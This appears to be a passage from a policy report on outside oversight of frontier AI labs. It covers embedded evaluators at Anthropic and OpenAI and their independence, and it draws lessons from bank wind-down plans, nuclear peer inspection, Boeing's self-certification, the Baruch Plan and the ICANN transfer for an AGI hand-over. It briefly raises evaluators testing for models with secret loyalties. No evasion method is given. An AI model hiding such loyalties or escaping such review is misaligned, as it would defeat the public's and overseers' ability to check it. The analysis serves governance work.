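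Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets its own standard that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but its managers have reason to stay on good terms with an important partner, and a harsh report could put the wider partnership at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

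Anthropic admits that the money should ideally come from a shared fund or the government, and says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet. That is a fair defence for a first year, but the largest developers could set up a shared fund themselves. Each could pay in according to how much computing power it uses, and an independent manager could assign the evaluators so that no company could reward a lenient one with another contract. Hassabis's body would work somewhat like this, though the industry as a whole might still press for easy tests.

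Transluce has refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still controls access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back in 2027 has a reason to soften its criticism in 2026. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because it might one day sell itself to OpenAI, which makes it harder for Goodfire to criticise the company. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence.

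Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. Companies pay their own auditors, but since the Enron scandal American law has barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and has made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord already have to name such a committee. They could let it choose the AI evaluator and allow only the committee to end the contract early.

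### A shortage of qualified people

METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both. Few other groups have its experience, so it is hard to insist on perfect independence or to replace a reviewer that performs badly. A mistake in METR's methods could give two of the leading developers the same false reassurance.

The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected a team of that size to spend most of its time reading internal documents and to leave something important unexamined. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Krell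 replied that those examiners have bigger teams and decades of practice.

Krell's criticism is strongest if people expect METR to vouch for the entire company. Six people can do useful work on a narrower question, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of review, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. The danger is that the developer may leave out an important claim. If it never claims that its models are free of secret loyalties, for example, the evaluators would have no claim on that subject to test.

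More money would bring in more people over time, and Hassabis wants pay high enough to attract leading researchers. But the people best qualified to review a frontier laboratory have often worked at one and may own its stock. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and waiting periods, which should help but would also reduce the already small number of candidates. The shortage would be slightly less severe for a review of control plans, since lawyers and security specialists could do much of it.

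### What evaluators may tell the public

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon could help someone make one, and competitors would like to know how a rival trains its systems. But the same details may be the evidence for an alarming conclusion.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

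Evaluators care greatly about this right to describe the limits on their work. METR has likewise promised that its report on Anthropic "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The right is a useful protection because a company that refuses many requests will look as if it has something to hide. But readers who learn that OpenAI removed important evidence still won't know how damaging it was.

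OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a model, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including those about internal models. Transluce can also take complaints to the committee. This is the only published link between an embedded evaluator and a body with that power. It would be worth copying at Anthropic, where METR could report to the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

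Employees may be more reluctant to talk than the contracts suggest. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff think they might be fired for speaking honestly. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. That would be a good start, but a written promise not to punish people for taking part would help more.

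### Reviews that take longer than the work they review

Apollo's pilot lasts four months. If a developer finished a new model every two months, it would have two newer models ready by the time the review ended. Hassabis's 30-day limit fits a commercial schedule better but leaves little time to investigate anything surprising. Even 30 days could be far too long for decisions made during development, such as whether to resume a test after a failure.

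Permanent evaluators reduce the delay because they don't have to learn how the company works each time. They can examine a training run in progress and recheck only the safety claims that a new model affects. Hassabis also proposes updating the tests about every quarter, so that developers aren't passing tests designed for weaker systems.

These measures speed up the reviewers, but the company can still go ahead before they finish. A rule that made the developer wait would solve that problem, but the delay would hurt the developer, especially if a rival did not have to wait too. Hassabis and Amodei both want the government to be able to impose such a rule on every frontier developer, which would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic rivals. Developers in other countries might still go ahead, although Hassabis would apply the test to any frontier model entering the American market.

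## Bank wind-down plans and nuclear plant reviews

Large American banks must write plans, known as living wills, for how they would be wound down if they failed, and regulators can reject those plans. This is the closest precedent for binding vetting of a company's AGI plans, because the reviewers must judge preparations for an event that may never happen. Nuclear power and aviation are looser comparisons. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an institute they fund, and a government regulator also oversees them. Boeing employees did much of the government's safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed.

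### How regulators can reject a bank's plan

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, created the living will requirement. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had not prepared for bankruptcy, and its collapse during the crisis disrupted the whole financial system. The government's alternative to letting a bank collapse was to rescue it. A living will must show how a company could go through bankruptcy without needing a rescue or causing that kind of damage. It covers which businesses the company would sell, how essential services would keep running and where the cash would come from. The company publishes part of the plan and gives regulators the rest in confidence.

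The reviewers are the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes the cycle:

1. The company files its plan, and each regulator reviews it.
2. If both find the plan "not credible" or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy, they reject it and list its deficiencies.
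3. The company must correct the deficiencies by a deadline.
4. If it fails to, the regulators can jointly make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth, activities or operations.
5. If the deficiencies remain two years after those measures began, the regulators can order the company to sell businesses or other assets, after consulting a council of senior financial regulators.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve can reject a wind-down plan only jointly. The FDIC's board found the 2013 plans of eleven large companies not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so the companies faced no sanctions.

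### The rejections of April 2016

On 13 April 2016 the two regulators announced they had rejected the plans of five of the country's largest banks. Several of the banks had not finished identifying their "shared services", the systems and staff that different parts of a bank rely on.

| Bank | Deficiencies that both regulators found |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Poor estimates of the cash its businesses would need; vague triggers for supporting subsidiaries and filing for bankruptcy |
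| Bank of New York Mellon | Shared services not fully identified; doubtful assumptions about a temporary "bridge" bank; slow progress in simplifying its legal structure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Poor cash estimates; too few workable options for selling businesses; weak support for its plan to shrink its trading; vague triggers |
| State Street | Shared services not fully identified; doubtful capital assumptions; poor cash estimates; weak criteria for its legal structure |
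| Wells Fargo | Serious errors in its figures; shared services not fully identified; no proof that it could split itself up as planned; weak criteria for its legal structure |

Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had not worked out clearly enough what should trigger action by their boards, even though they could tie the triggers to amounts of cash and capital. A company that pledged to hand over AGI would find it much harder to define when a model becomes AGI.

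The regulators disagreed about two other banks. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so both banks had until July 2017 to fix the problems, with no immediate threat of sanctions. Citigroup did best, because neither regulator found a deficiency in its plan, although both wanted improvements.

### The restrictions on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) explained their objections to Wells Fargo's wind-down plan in a 12 April letter to the bank's chief executive, John Stumpf. The bank had made such serious errors that it had to resubmit the plan's financial information. Its original figures for available cash were inconsistent with the plan's premise that the bank had failed. Wells Fargo proposed to split its main bank into regional units and sell them, but it had not shown which services, key staff and technology each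 unit would need. Its criteria for a simpler legal structure were vague, and separate, commercially focused principles could have overridden them.

Wells Fargo had until 1 October to respond. It told the regulators that it believed it had corrected the deficiencies, but they accepted only one of its three corrections. On 13 December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). The other four banks had fixed their deficiencies by the time of this announcement. If Wells Fargo's next attempt also failed, the regulators would freeze the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer assets, and after two years they could force sales.

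Wells Fargo filed a revised plan in March 2017, and the regulators lifted the restrictions on 24 April, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). The bank had solved in a few months problems that the regulators had been raising since 2014, which suggests that the restrictions on growth prompted it to act.

But regulators did not accept Wells Fargo's wind-down plan until almost 22 months after the original filing. They could not have forced the bank to sell anything before December 2018, nearly three and a half years after that filing, and it stayed open throughout.

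The reviews also changed how banks operate. By 2016 many had rewritten contracts so that important suppliers would keep serving them during a bankruptcy, and all eight had agreed to terms that temporarily stop trading partners from cancelling certain contracts. None of the eight has failed since, so nobody knows how well their plans would work.

### The American bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology start-ups, was too small for the joint Dodd-Frank review, which by then generally covered only companies with at least $250 billion in assets. A separate FDIC rule required it to file a plan, but the FDIC suspended that rule in 2018 and did not revive it for banks of this size until 2021. Without the suspension, the bank would probably have filed in 2019, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). The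 bank filed its first plan, the *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022), in December 2022 and failed in March 2023.

The table compares it with the two other large American banks that failed that spring. The FDIC's model timeline allowed 90 days for final preparations.

| Bank | Assets | State of its plan | Final preparation time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | First plan, still under review | 1 day | Bridge bank, sold after 16 days |
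| Signature Bank | $110 billion | None, because the first was due in June 2023 | 2 days | Bridge bank, sold after 8 days |
| First Republic Bank | $229 billion | Third plan, still under review | 4 days | Sold to JPMorgan Chase the day it closed |

FDIC officials later said that Silicon Valley Bank's wind-down plan did not include a list of potential buyers or the amount of cash the bank would need. A pledge to hand over control of AGI would have much the same gap if it did not name a recipient. The FDIC division that manages failed banks' affairs got access to the plan on 9 March, the day before the bank closed. Its staff generally did not know the agency's new procedures for large regional banks, so they used procedures written for other banks.

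The authorities therefore improvised much of their response. The FDIC first moved Silicon Valley Bank's insured deposits into a newly created bank. After the government decided to protect all depositors, the FDIC moved every deposit and almost all the assets into a bridge bank, which it runs until it finds a buyer. Customers of both bridge banks withdrew large sums anyway. Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, argued in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) that bridge banks tend to lose value like a "melting ice cube" and that selling a failed bank over a weekend is generally better.

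### Why Switzerland did not use Credit Suisse's plan

Credit Suisse was one of the world's most important banks, and the Swiss authorities had prepared for its failure in much more detail. Their main option was a "bail-in", which would have wiped out shareholders and turned bonds into new shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers rebuilt the bank's capital. On 19 March 2023 the government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other giant bank, and used emergency powers to push it through.

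The Swiss authorities chose not to use the bail-in, although the regulator said it was ready. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued afterwards that following the official plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Markets were already nervous after the American bank failures, and ministers preferred a deal with a known buyer to a procedure that nobody had used on such a large bank.

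Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission also saw possible legal challenges under American securities law, because some of the bonds belonged to American investors, according to a Financial Stability Board review that Hill cites. The takeover made the question moot, but a central part of the plan still depended on an unsettled point of another country's law when the crisis came.

An AGI hand-over could easily depend on foreign law in the same way, for instance if the developer's data centres were in several countries. Outside approval also binds the company that wrote the plan but may not bind the government, which might set the plan aside if it saw a safer or more convenient recipient.

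### What an unrehearsed plan is worth

The FDIC had expected a large bank to fail quickly, with a run on deposits the likely cause, as one of its senior officials told an advisory committee in November 2022. But the agency had not practised for this across its divisions. An exercise on Signature Bank that month was a staff discussion of three questions. Officials had drafted a proposal for a full simulation of a bridge bank, but real banks failed before it took place.

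The FDIC Office of Inspector General attributed some of the confusion that followed to this lack of practice. Some officials who had to sit on the bridge banks' boards said they had received no training for the role. Two divisions duplicated each other's work and sent the failed banks' staff separate requests for data. The FDIC still found buyers for all three banks, helped by its long experience with smaller failures and by Federal Reserve loans that reached a total of $273 billion.

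A hand-over of AGI would have no such experience behind it. A written plan might give control to a public body whose engineers had never used the system, or assume that a cloud provider would take orders from people it had never dealt with. A reviewer could test the plan by declaring, without warning, that the trigger had occurred. Within 24 hours, the recipient's staff should be able to stop a training run and give the model orders, and the executives who had lost authority should no longer be able to do either. The drill would reveal missing passwords, contracts and people, though not whether those executives would cooperate in a real hand-over.

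American regulators have partly reached the same view. In 2024 the FDIC began requiring periodic tests of what insured banks could do in a failure. Under Hill, it has cut the written requirements. In June 2026 it proposed to reduce the information in banks' wind-down plans by more than half, Seay (2026) reported, and to let larger banks pay less for deposit insurance if they could show they were ready for a failure. They could do so by quickly filling an online data room for buyers or giving the FDIC access to internal systems, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). The FDIC has also excused insured banks from filing plans in October 2026 and in 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

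A test of readiness is probably more useful than a long document. But in 2025 the FDIC also waived the standard, which Hill considered highly subjective, for judging whether an insured bank's plan was credible. Without it, reviewers have a harder time rejecting a plan that a bank could carry out competently but that rests on bad assumptions.

According to the law firm Freshfields, these changes don't affect the joint Dodd-Frank reviews, but Hill writes in his *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expects to discuss changing those reviews with the Federal Reserve. In the latest round, the Federal Reserve and FDIC found no deficiencies or lesser shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks or of 56 foreign ones (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). The banks may have improved, the regulators may have become more lenient,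 or both.

Jonathan Gould, who heads another bank regulator and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote on those results. Gould (2026) expects that a giant bank's failure will "almost certainly not" go according to its plan. He also called the process "extralegal", because the regulators have used their letters to impose binding requirements without first seeking public comment. A reviewer with the power to reject an AGI plan could likewise keep adding demands, so the law or contract that creates this power should specify what a plan must contain and how the reviewer can change the rules.

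### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police higher standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, usually for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview employees and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

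INPO can't fine a plant or close it. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, because the industry's chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and partly from insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law adds to the pressure, because a serious accident at any plant could cost every operator more than $100 million per reactor. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

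The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant, and INPO has relied on that threat. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO understood the problems well and criticised the management for years, with little success. The utility's directors acted only after March 1987, when the NRC closed the plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the board that the utility's recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

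American plants have improved greatly since 1980, when they produced a little under 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power. They now produce about 90%. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical plant to fewer than one. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because it has covered every plant since the beginning and there is no group of uninspected plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules on training and equipment after the same accident and put its own inspectors at every site, and owners closed some of the worst plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and bringing them under fewer owners had raised their output by about 10%.

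Both reviewers can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found it. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002.

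INPO's reports are also confidential, which its defenders think makes operators more candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies from a public-interest group. People who live near a plant therefore can't read its INPO rating.

Frontier developers could set up a similar institute, and a disaster at one might well lead governments to restrict all of them. But in INPO's early years most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they operated. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be far more reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect them.

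### Boeing's employees as government reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design in the United States. It has never had enough engineers to check all the details itself, so it has long let some employees of aircraft makers approve work on its behalf. Originally the FAA appointed these employees and dealt with them directly. Under an arrangement that began at Boeing in 2009, the company chose and managed them, and the FAA supervised the programme as a whole.

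Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It could push the plane's nose down automatically, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

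A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and had found the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

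Boeing's reviewers had the technical knowledge and access that outside evaluators of AI often lack. But their pay and promotion depended on Boeing, which had a strong commercial reason to avoid costly new pilot training. The evaluators who entered AI laboratories in 2026 at least work for other organizations. AI companies' internal safety teams are in much the same position as Boeing's reviewers, and a government short of experts might be tempted to rely on them in the same way.

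Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA has also used stronger penalties. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month and kept that limit until October 2025.

### When outside review has force

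Regulators limited the growth of both Wells Fargo and Boeing, a step they can take more readily than ordering a shutdown. The delay at Davis-Besse suggests that even a regulator with clear authority hesitates to close a working business. A reviewer of AGI plans would probably need a similar middle option, such as capping the computing power a developer may use for training until it corrects its plan. The cap would have to take effect quickly, because two years of warnings, as at the banks, would give the developer time to finish the system that the plan was meant to cover.

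The reviewer also needs a source of information and income that the company doesn't control. INPO's teams see the work firsthand, and a plant's managers can't decide whether their inspectors get promoted. An institute like INPO still depends on the industry as a whole, so a public regulator is important when the members would all prefer to ignore a problem. If there are several reviewers, one objection should be enough to hold up a plan. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided a formal rejection because both bank regulators had to agree to reject a plan.

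Bank regulators can also transfer control of a failing bank to an existing body without the bank's consent, which no reviewer of AI companies can do with an AI system. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, California's banking regulator closed it and appointed the FDIC to take over. The FDIC already had trained staff, money and legal authority, so control changed hands within a day even though the bank's wind-down plan was unfinished. No equivalent body exists to take over an AGI system, even if its developer agreed to give it up.

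## Two attempts to hand over control of a technology

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy, and eventually its own bombs, under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and both countries went on building weapons. In 2014 the United States offered to give up its oversight of the internet's naming system, and it did so in October 2016. Both times the American government wanted safeguards in place before it gave up control, but the internet safeguards had to be accepted by the organisation that stood to gain from the transfer rather than by a rival country.

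### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had atomic bombs. In November 1945 it agreed with Britain and Canada to seek international control of the technology. A committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

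The consultants did not think inspectors could reliably enforce a treaty banning the bomb. Mines and reactors that supply power stations can also supply weapons, so inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant was being used unlawfully. The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, attached to the United Nations, should control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own every plant that made material suitable for bombs. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Under licence, countries could still run research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually generate some power. Any uranium mine opened by someone other than the Authority would be a warning sign in itself.

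The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would face other countries with plants of their own. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the consultants thought such a government would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat.

The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could lease countries plutonium and uranium that had been "denatured" to make them unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is impossible. The Authority could have corrected the mistake later, because one of its jobs was to keep revising which work counted as safe or dangerous, but countries might already have had the material by then.

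### How the United States would give up its monopoly

The consultants expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years whatever happened. Under their plan, the United States would give it up in stages, handing over knowledge and physical assets separately.

Acheson's committee described four points at which the United States would release information:

1. During the United Nations talks, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
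2. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When it was ready to run industrial plants, it would receive the practical know-how for them.
4. Last of all, when it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a country up to a year if it could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The physical transfer would follow a similar order, with raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives.

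Neither the consultants nor the committee set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. The country would have to stop at some stage, but its government would decide when to accept that obligation. The existing plants would also stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the consultants assured readers that if the plan collapsed, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

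The consultants had not wanted to write about stages. Wu reports that they feared it would imply distrust of other countries and make the plan look like an American design. Acheson's committee insisted on including them. One member, Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, argued that the United States had sent most of its troops home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power.

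### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added punishments.

The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences: having or using a bomb illegally, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. He reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time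 for debate.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. They accepted that their plan could only give warning of a violation, because they thought no plan could offer complete security. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public how important it was to remove the veto, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this left him little room to compromise.

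Baruch was clearer than the consultants about when the United States would disarm, but his terms were hardly more generous. The United States would wait until the control system was working and the punishments were in place before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

### Who had to go first

Under this order, the Soviet Union had to let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. In his comparison, Baruch was asking to see both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

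Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn without losing much. They attribute the veto to Baruch's plan, but the stages in the Acheson-Lilienthal report also began with raw materials and ended with bombs. A more conciliatory negotiator would therefore have faced the same problem unless he had changed the stages.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by reversing the order. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out how to check compliance. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Each government wanted the other to trust it and take the step that would be hardest to undo.

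Gromyko also rejected any loss of the veto, and in July he told a committee that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council's system, where his government had a veto. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but not inspectors who stayed in the country. Most of the commission thought the Soviet proposals almost ignored the problem of hidden plants.

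Stalin would probably have refused a fairer sequence too. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). American support was also weak. Many officials thought the bomb gave them power in other negotiations and expected to keep their lead for years. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

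An inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, whatever the order of steps. For these reasons, Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. The episode is good evidence that the order of steps can block an agreement between rivals, but it doesn't show that a better order would have produced one.

### The vote and what followed

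On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy.

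The talks continued for almost three more years. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. That autumn, the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November. The number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

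### What the US government held over the internet's names

Computers find a website by turning its name into a numerical address. The root zone, at the top of this naming system, is a short file that lists where to find the servers for each ending, such as .com or .de. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, manages changes to this file. It also allocates blocks of internet addresses to regional bodies and keeps the registers of codes that internet software relies on.

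Until 2016 ICANN did this work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA paid ICANN nothing. NTIA checked that each proposed change to the root zone had followed the agreed procedure, and then the company Verisign published the change. The contract gave NTIA some influence because it could in principle choose another operator. In March 2012 NTIA turned down ICANN's first bid for a new contract, and it awarded ICANN the contract only after a second round of bidding.

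American officials had described this role as temporary since the late 1990s. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made it harder to defend abroad, and some governments wanted a United Nations agency to take over. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments, civil society groups and users who already took part in ICANN's work. It asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan, which had to have broad support and meet four criteria:

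- support and improve this shared way of governing the system;
- keep the naming system secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of the customers and partners who relied on ICANN's services;
- keep the internet open.

Before anyone began writing a plan, NTIA also said it would not accept one that replaced it with a government or an organisation of governments, the kind of recipient it most feared.

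### The plan and the power to remove ICANN's board

A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities with an interest in the system began work in July 2014. It asked the communities that used the three services (names, addresses and technical codes) to write their own parts of the plan, then combined the parts. ICANN's managers organised the process but did not control the text.

The drafters soon found that the technical work was the easier part to arrange. ICANN would still do it, through a new affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers. But once the contract ended, nobody outside ICANN would be able to discipline its board. A second group therefore wrote new rules for ICANN, and the communities made their approval of the transfer conditional on those rules.

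The rules created the Empowered Community, a body with five members. Three represent the organisations responsible for internet addresses, for country endings such as .de, and for general endings such as .com. The other two are committees that represent individual users and governments. Acting together, the members can reject ICANN's budgets and strategic plans, block changes to its most important bylaws, and remove directors. Removing the whole board except the chief executive requires four of the five to agree and no more than one to object, so the governments' committee can neither force nor block this alone.

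The Empowered Community is also a legal entity under California law with a statutory right to appoint and remove directors, so it could ask a court to enforce a removal. It can support moving the naming work to another operator if ICANN does it badly. Its weakness is that businesses selling domain names have a large say in who speaks for it, and most internet users have never heard of it.

ICANN sent the finished plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016. By ICANN's count, the participants had held more than 600 meetings and calls. The work had taken so long that NTIA had to extend the contract by a year, from September 2015 to September 2016.

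### The government's assessment, Congress and the courts

On 9 June 2016 NTIA reported that the plan met its criteria. ICANN had by then adopted the new bylaws, which would take effect when the contract ended. ICANN and Verisign ran the new system for changing the root zone alongside the old one for three months and compared the results. American regulators had not completed a comparable rehearsal before the bank failures of 2023.

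Opponents in Congress feared that authoritarian governments would use ICANN to censor the internet. Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the transfer, first until September 2015 and then until September 2016. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress time to review the plan, but the Senate never passed it. Senator Ted Cruz led a last attempt to renew the spending ban in September 2016, but Congress left the ban out of that month's budget law.

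Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transfer. They argued, among other things, that NTIA was giving away government property without Congress's permission. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already concluded that the naming system was unlikely to be government property. On 30 September, Judge George Hanks refused to intervene. The contract expired that night, and the transfer was complete on 1 October 2016.

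Users noticed no change, and ICANN has not been used for the censorship that some had feared. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, such as .ru. ICANN declined, saying it did not take sides or cut off countries. This is only one case, and ICANN also had a strong interest in refusing, because other governments would have made similar requests if it had agreed.

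### The two cases compared

The table sets both transfers beside a hand-over of AGI by one of today's frontier developers.

| Point | Atomic energy, 1946 | Internet naming, 2014–2016 | An AGI hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder gives up | Bombs, plants, materials and know-how | A contract and the right to check changes to a file | Authority over a model and the computers that run it |
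| Value to the holder | Very high, as a counterweight to the Soviet army | Low, mostly influence and prestige | Very high, in money and perhaps military power |
| Rivals | The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb in secret | No competing system with wide use | Several companies, in more than one country |
| Whether the recipient exists | No, only on paper | Yes, ICANN was already doing the work | No |
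| Whether the holder can reverse it | Fairly easily at first, because the plants stayed in the United States, but not once others had the knowledge | With difficulty, although ICANN remains subject to American law | Easily, if the holder has kept a copy |

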